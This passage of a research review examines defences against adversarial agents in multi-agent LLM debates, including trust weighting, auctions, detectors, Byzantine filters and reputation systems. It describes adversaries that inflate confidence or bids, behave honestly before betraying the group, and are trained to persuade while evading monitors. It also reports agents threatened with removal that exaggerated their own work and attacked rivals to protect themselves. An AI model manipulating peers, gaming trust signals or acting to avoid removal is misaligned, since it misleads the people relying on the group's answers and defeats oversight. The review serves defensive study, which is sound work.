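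The loss can be much larger when the agents often start out wrong. In Kimura and colleagues' experiment, an immediate vote would be right on every question where one agent started wrong. Where two started wrong, it could be right only by winning a tie. The comparison here assumes that the vote always fails in those cases, and it leaves out questions on which the three agents all start out right or all start out wrong. Debate with interruptions then beats voting if fewer than about 70% of the remaining questions begin with a correct majority. For debate in a fixed order, the threshold is 54%. If the agents' errors are independent, voting becomes the better choice when individual accuracy rises above these same thresholds.

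Whether isolation helps also depends on how strong the other agents are. On Nilayam and colleagues' figures, isolation would leave the Llama agents more accurate than discussion with a gpt-oss-120b agent of unknown intent only if the chance that it was hostile exceeded about 55%. Isolating agents as a precaution can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when one agent knows much more than the others.

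Greater connectivity also helps a group share information, as Motger and colleagues note in their survey. This matters most when agents hold different evidence. If only one agent has the document that answers a question, the others can't find the answer by rereading their own work, and they will outvote that agent whenever they agree on a different answer.

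## Can turns and tokens be given out by trust or by bidding?

Uniform limits restrict a well-informed agent as tightly as an adversary. A program could instead give more tokens, readers or voting weight to the agents that seem most reliable, or let agents bid for the chance to speak. Either approach needs a way to tell an adversary from an honest agent that disagrees with the others.

### Halving an agent's weight

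Suppose four agents share 1,200 tokens per round in proportion to their weights. All the weights start at 1, and the program halves an agent's weight each time a checker flags an error in its message. The table shows how many tokens each agent then gets.

| Flags so far | Adversary | Honest agent A | Honest agents B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Adversary, once | 171 | 343 | 343 |
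| Adversary, twice | 92 | 369 | 369 |
| Agent A, once, by mistake | 343 | 171 | 343 |

When the checker flags A by mistake, A loses as much as the adversary would have, and the adversary gains 43 tokens without doing anything. This is most harmful if the checker treats disagreement with the majority as an error, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

Mistaken flags also add up. If the checker wrongly flags each of the three honest agents in 10% of rounds, and its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one of them in 27% of rounds and in 79% of five-round debates.

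Even correctly flagging the adversary does little to prevent persuasion, because 92 tokens are still enough for a short wrong answer. The adversary keeps its full vote unless the program also weights votes.

### Signals that agents supply themselves

Trust can determine who reads whom. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, gave each link from a sender to a reader a weight of

W = C × R × I / S

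C estimates the sender's ability from the size of its model and the amount of training data. R is the sender's average stated confidence so far, I measures how much its text has differed from the reader's, and S is the number of exchanges it has missed. Each reader then sees only the senders whose weights are at least the average for that reader.

Sun and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of eight sets. The average score was 69.4%, compared with 60.5% when every agent read every other. Agents no longer took part equally. On competition maths, Qwen averaged 11.5 exchanges per question and Gemma 5.5, whereas each would have had 13.6 in a fully connected debate. Choosing links by stated confidence alone did not help, scoring 62.1%, slightly less than the 62.7% for a sparse network without such weighting.

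None of the agents was adversarial, but an adversary could raise its own weight in several ways. It could claim high confidence, although the program limits the benefit by counting any opening score above 0.8 as 0.8. It could also word its messages differently from everyone else's, which raises I. Past participation then reinforces the advantage. By the third round of a five-agent debate, a sender can have had up to eight exchanges. One that missed two has twice the weight of an otherwise identical sender that missed four. (The formula as printed divides by zero for a sender that has missed none, so a working program must handle that case separately.)

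Cutting every link with a below-average weight can leave a reader with only one sender, even if that sender's lead is small. Suppose a reader can receive messages from three honest agents with weights of 1.0 and an adversary with a weight of 1.2. The average is 1.05, so the program cuts all three honest agents and the reader sees only the adversary's messages. Honest agents' weights would normally vary, which makes this result less likely.

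Bidding makes agents compete directly for tokens. *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DALA, a system in which each agent drafts a message and a trained network predicts how much the message would help the team. The agent's bid is roughly this predicted value divided by the message's length. The program then picks the set of messages that has the highest total bid while staying within the round's token budget. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total of the other agents' winning bids.

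Suppose there is room for 300 tokens. A bids 5 for a message of 200 tokens, while B bids 4 and C bids 3 for messages of 100 tokens each. A and B win. Without A, B and C would have won with bids totaling 7. With A present, the others' winning bids total only 4, so A pays the difference, 3.

Now suppose that C is an adversary and bids 10. A and C win, and C pays 4, which is the 9 that A and B would have achieved without C minus A's bid of 5. C would still pay 4 if it bid 1,000. Economists value this payment rule because it gives bidders no reason to misstate what winning is worth to them. But an adversary may truly value the chance to mislead the group at 10. The auction reveals how much an agent wants to speak, which can be very different from how much the group would gain from listening.

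DALA relies on training to make those two things match. During training, every agent receives a reward when the team makes progress, and winners lose part of it through their payments. An adversary doesn't share the team's aim, so this reward gives it no reason to bid modestly. The payments also penalize winners only during training. After that, a winner uses tokens from a budget that all the agents share, so an adversary that wins leaves fewer for the others.

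How easily an adversary could inflate its bid depends on who calculates the bid. If the organiser runs the network that values messages, the adversary has to find a wrong message that the network rates highly. If outside agents submit their own bids, the adversary can name any number.

Fan and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 for every agent and split the information needed for each problem among them. On grade-school maths, DALA scored 96.2% using 6.2 million tokens, while a debate without an auction scored 90.2% using 22 million. They didn't test an adversary, but one experiment shows how much the method depends on informative bids. When they replaced the learned values with a crude rule, such as one based on message length, accuracy on a broad set of academic questions fell from 84.3% to 75.8%, below the 82.1% scored by a single agent.

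The auction can also remove the reasoning steps that agents need to find one another's mistakes. When messages are shortened, a wrong answer given without reasoning loses less than a proof does. With a tight budget, agents answering science and maths questions sent a full message only 2.1% of the time, sent keywords 48.9% of the time, and stayed silent 33.4% of the time.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) reports Prakash's finding that assigning work according to agents' claims about their own quality produced worse results than assigning it at random.

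### Scores from a detector or a reader

A program can score the messages themselves instead of relying on self-reported signals. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) trained a small Qwen model to do this on more than 100,000 pairs of examples from simulated attacks. Each protected agent runs a copy of the detector. After every round, the protected agent blocks the k agents with the lowest scores and never reads their messages again, though agents that haven't blocked them still can.

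The tests used five honest agents and three adversaries. Across six sets of questions, the detector classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of adversaries. These error rates don't support Feng and Pan's description of detection as near-perfect within two rounds. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the five honest agents, it flags at least one of them 41% of the time.

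By the third round, the group's accuracy had recovered to between 90% and 94% under three of the attacks and between 83% and 88% under the other three. Without an attack, it was 97% to 98%. Feng and Pan attribute the weaker recovery to stronger attacks. However, the detector hadn't been trained on those three attacks, so unfamiliarity could explain the difference equally well. Feng and Pan also discuss adversaries that imitate good messages or distort the debate gradually, but they didn't test any.

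Blocking the lowest scorers is also risky when every agent is honest, because the rule always blocks k agents in the first round, even if the scores barely differ. The block is permanent, so an agent that starts badly can't regain its readers by finding the right answer later.

Agents can instead judge each message afresh. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" participant may behave arbitrarily. Each agent scores its own answer and its peers' answers from 0 to 1. It then drops up to a set number, F, of the peers it rated below itself, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. Peers can't influence the scores by claiming to be confident.

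The method also requires a network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside the group. If each agent also has at most F unreliable neighbours, every peer that a reader keeps has a score at least as high as the reader's lowest score for a reliable agent. This guarantee covers only scores, so it doesn't rule out a false argument that the reader finds convincing.

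Lee and colleagues compared their filter with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that trusts senders' stated confidence. They used six honest agents, two of them weak, and an adversary that gave stored wrong answers with a claimed confidence of 1. On 100 competition maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and GPT-3.5 as the weak one, the honest majority was right 78% of the time with the new filter and 49% with CP-WBFT. (These figures are for a fully connected network.)

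They also tested four GPT-5.6 Sol agents against three adversaries on contest maths problems. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems with the new filter and on 10.0% with CP-WBFT. But the honest agents had all been right on every problem before reading anyone else's answer, so an immediate majority vote would have scored 100%. The filter prevented the large drop in accuracy seen with CP-WBFT, but some harmful persuasion still got through.

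The filter can also stop a reader from correcting its own mistakes. Suppose agent B in the gem example joins a larger panel, is 90% confident in its wrong total of 560, and gives A's correct total of 595 a score of 60%. If that score is among the F lowest, B drops the one message that could have corrected it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident agents may stay stuck on wrong answers this way.

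Scoring every peer takes extra compute. Seven agents debating for six rounds make 91 model calls with this filter, compared with 49 if they only answer and revise. The agents also have to read a long message before they can reject it, so an adversary can still waste their tokens. The filter only keeps rejected messages out of the revision prompt.

### Records built over many questions

If the same agents answer many questions, the organiser can base trust on their records. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) squares each agent's accuracy on questions with known answers to get a trust weight, so an agent that is right on 80% of them gets 0.64. The program includes this weight in the prompts of the agents that read its output. In one version the weights stay fixed after a trial period, and in another the program updates them on a random 20% of later questions.

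With fixed weights, an adversary can answer honestly during the trial and attack afterwards without losing trust. Random checks make this riskier. An adversary that attacks three questions has a 51% chance of avoiding every check, and one that attacks ten has an 11% chance. However, the program judges agents on their opening answers, before other agents have influenced them. This is a sensible way to measure an honest agent's ability, but an adversary could open with the right answer and argue for a wrong one in later rounds.

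Reputation can also respond too slowly. *DART* (2026) tested reputation-based task assignment against three malicious agents that first built up trust. They received 12.4% of the tasks in the first 50 rounds. The system removed one at round 32, soon after its attack began, but took until rounds 41 and 50 to remove the other two, which sometimes behaved honestly. The success rate fell to 87.6% during the attack and later recovered to 99.8%. A debate might have only a few rounds, so a reputation system like this needs agents to keep the same identities across many debates.

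*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines agents' records with checks on their current answers. It weights the final answer but does not control speaking time, message length or who reads whom.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten agents asked to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If voting weight depends only on past performance, the malicious agents win the vote when each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent.

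MiniRep therefore scores each answer before the vote. The quality score combines the answer's agreement with other answers and an assessment by a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which checks the answer against the question. A separate model checks for signs of manipulation. The program uses these signals to adjust the agents' historical weights, selects seven of the ten agents and takes a weighted vote. It updates their records only after the vote. A flagged agent keeps a penalty for the next three tasks.

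The program also caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model, because copies tend to repeat one another's mistakes. This agrees with the earlier finding that an honest agent from another model family made a panel harder to mislead. But the cap works only if the organiser knows which model each agent uses. An attacker that can register false identities (a Sybil attack) might also be able to misreport its models or use several different ones.

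The experiments covered seven attacks.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer with the greatest expected effect |
| Diverse collusion | Support one wrong conclusion with different submissions |
| On-off | Build good records, then attack every task |
| Adaptive | Build good records, then let only some members attack |
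| Arithmetic change | Alter one operation in an honest solution |
| Boundary change | Alter a limit or a fixed value in an honest solution |

Each test had ten agents, three of which could be malicious. Zhang and colleagues used four mixtures of strong and weak models and four ways of choosing the malicious agents, which gave 112 attack conditions for each set of 100 tasks. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a plain majority vote and Beta, an established reputation formula. The table shows average scores.

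| Tasks and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming, tasks solved | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, exact matches | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

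On maths, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. It did so in 55 of the 56 conditions where all or most agents used strong models, but in only 29 of the other 56.

MiniRep's lead on maths was 7.6 points under attack and 7.5 points without an attack. Most of its advantage seems to come from choosing better answers in general, perhaps because of the verifier, rather than from resisting attacks. The programming results are too close to distinguish from chance, and MiniRep scored slightly higher under attack than without one.

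The tests in which agents behave well and then betray the others were also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues report eight programming conditions with these attacks, which they call on-off and adaptive. MiniRep beat the best other method in five conditions, by one to three points, or one to three tasks. It tied in two and lost in one.

These experiments replayed stored answers, with no debate rounds. Every method received the same answers, which made the comparison fair, but no agent could persuade or crowd out another. In a real debate, the honest agents might adopt the adversary's answer before MiniRep reduced the adversary's weight. Agreement would then count in favour of the wrong answer. Colluders that use different models could have a similar effect without any discussion, especially on hard questions where honest agents' answers are scattered.

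### Filters against a trained insider

Most of these tests used adversaries with little preparation, but Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained one to mislead a group. Three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents and one adversary, based on the smaller Qwen3-4B, debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The adversary always defended a wrong option the experimenters had chosen.

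The adversary first practised against a model trained on about 3,000 recorded debates to imitate the honest agents and predict how they would respond to different messages. It then refined its approach in about 3,000 debates with the real agents. During each test debate, it wrote several drafts and sent the one that the model predicted would be most persuasive.

An adversary's private preparation can greatly increase the influence of its public messages. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4% when the adversary was trained and also selected among drafts. Training contributed more than draft selection, since accuracy fell to 31.9% with training alone and to 55.2% with draft selection alone. The drafts method from Amayuelas and colleagues' earlier attack left accuracy at 57.8% in the same setting.

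Ju and colleagues then tested four defences.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Discarding outliers, adapted from numerical consensus | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| The reader's own scores (Lee and colleagues' filter) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Stated confidence (CP-WBFT) | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Training honest agents against the attack | 71.3% | 68.8% |

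The first three defences limited the damage but left accuracy more than 20 points below its usual level. The adversary hadn't trained against any of them, and one that had might lower accuracy further. The reader's own scores gave much less protection than in Lee and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that this adversary had learned to write messages that readers found convincing, whereas theirs only repeated stored answers.

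A filter can also obstruct honest agents. Ju and colleagues tested the defences in a game where three honest agents had to agree on a number. Without an adversary, the reader's filter lowered the agreement rate from 45.8% to 25.1%. When the trained adversary took part, the rate was about 14% with or without the filter.

The same game offers some support for controlling who reads whom. The adversary did the most harm when it could reach all the honest agents, and it was ineffective when connected to only one. An allocation rule could limit the harm by reliably giving the adversary few readers, but it would first have to identify the adversary.

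A language-model monitor that read the debate transcripts identified the trained adversary in 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% when the adversary used the strongest earlier attack. It also flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no adversary. A program that halved the weight of whichever agent this monitor named would seldom penalise the trained adversary and would often penalise honest agents.

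The most effective defence trained the honest agents and left the allocation of turns and tokens unchanged. Ju and colleagues collected debates in which the adversary had influenced these agents, then trained them to prefer the answers they would have given without the adversary. The training also raised accuracy under the strongest earlier attack from 42.8% to 68.1%.

The method rewards consistency, though, and an agent's original answer may be wrong. Accuracy without an attack didn't fall, but the honest agents were copies of one model and had little to learn from one another, so it is unclear whether they would still accept correction from a better-informed peer. Ju and colleagues also didn't train a new adversary against the hardened agents.

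### Competition and conduct

Rewarding agents for winning attention could also make honest agents behave worse. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 that only one agent could win and that the platform would remove the loser. That threat is a much stronger pressure than competing for a turn.

The threat made agents exaggerate the quality of their own proposals, attack others and use inflammatory language. Ma and colleagues had a language model rate this behaviour and combined the ratings into a competition score. On difficult search questions, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. The effect was much larger when agents wrote persuasive essays, which had no single right answer. The score rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and a rating of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

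Adding a judge that commented fairly on each proposal improved conduct. In the essay debates, it lowered the competition score from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised the factual rating to 0.36. On the search questions, however, accuracy fell further, from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses needed to find an answer. Rules that reward agents for pleasing a judge could therefore make debates more orderly without improving the answers.

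The experimenters also had agents vote on the worst proposal. This reduced competitive behaviour in the proposals, and the votes broadly matched the models' general ability. But as the group eliminated agents over the rounds, voters increasingly criticised rivals to protect themselves. If peer votes determined who received tokens, an honest agent might also criticise rivals to keep its share, and an adversary could use its vote to take tokens from the agent most likely to expose it.
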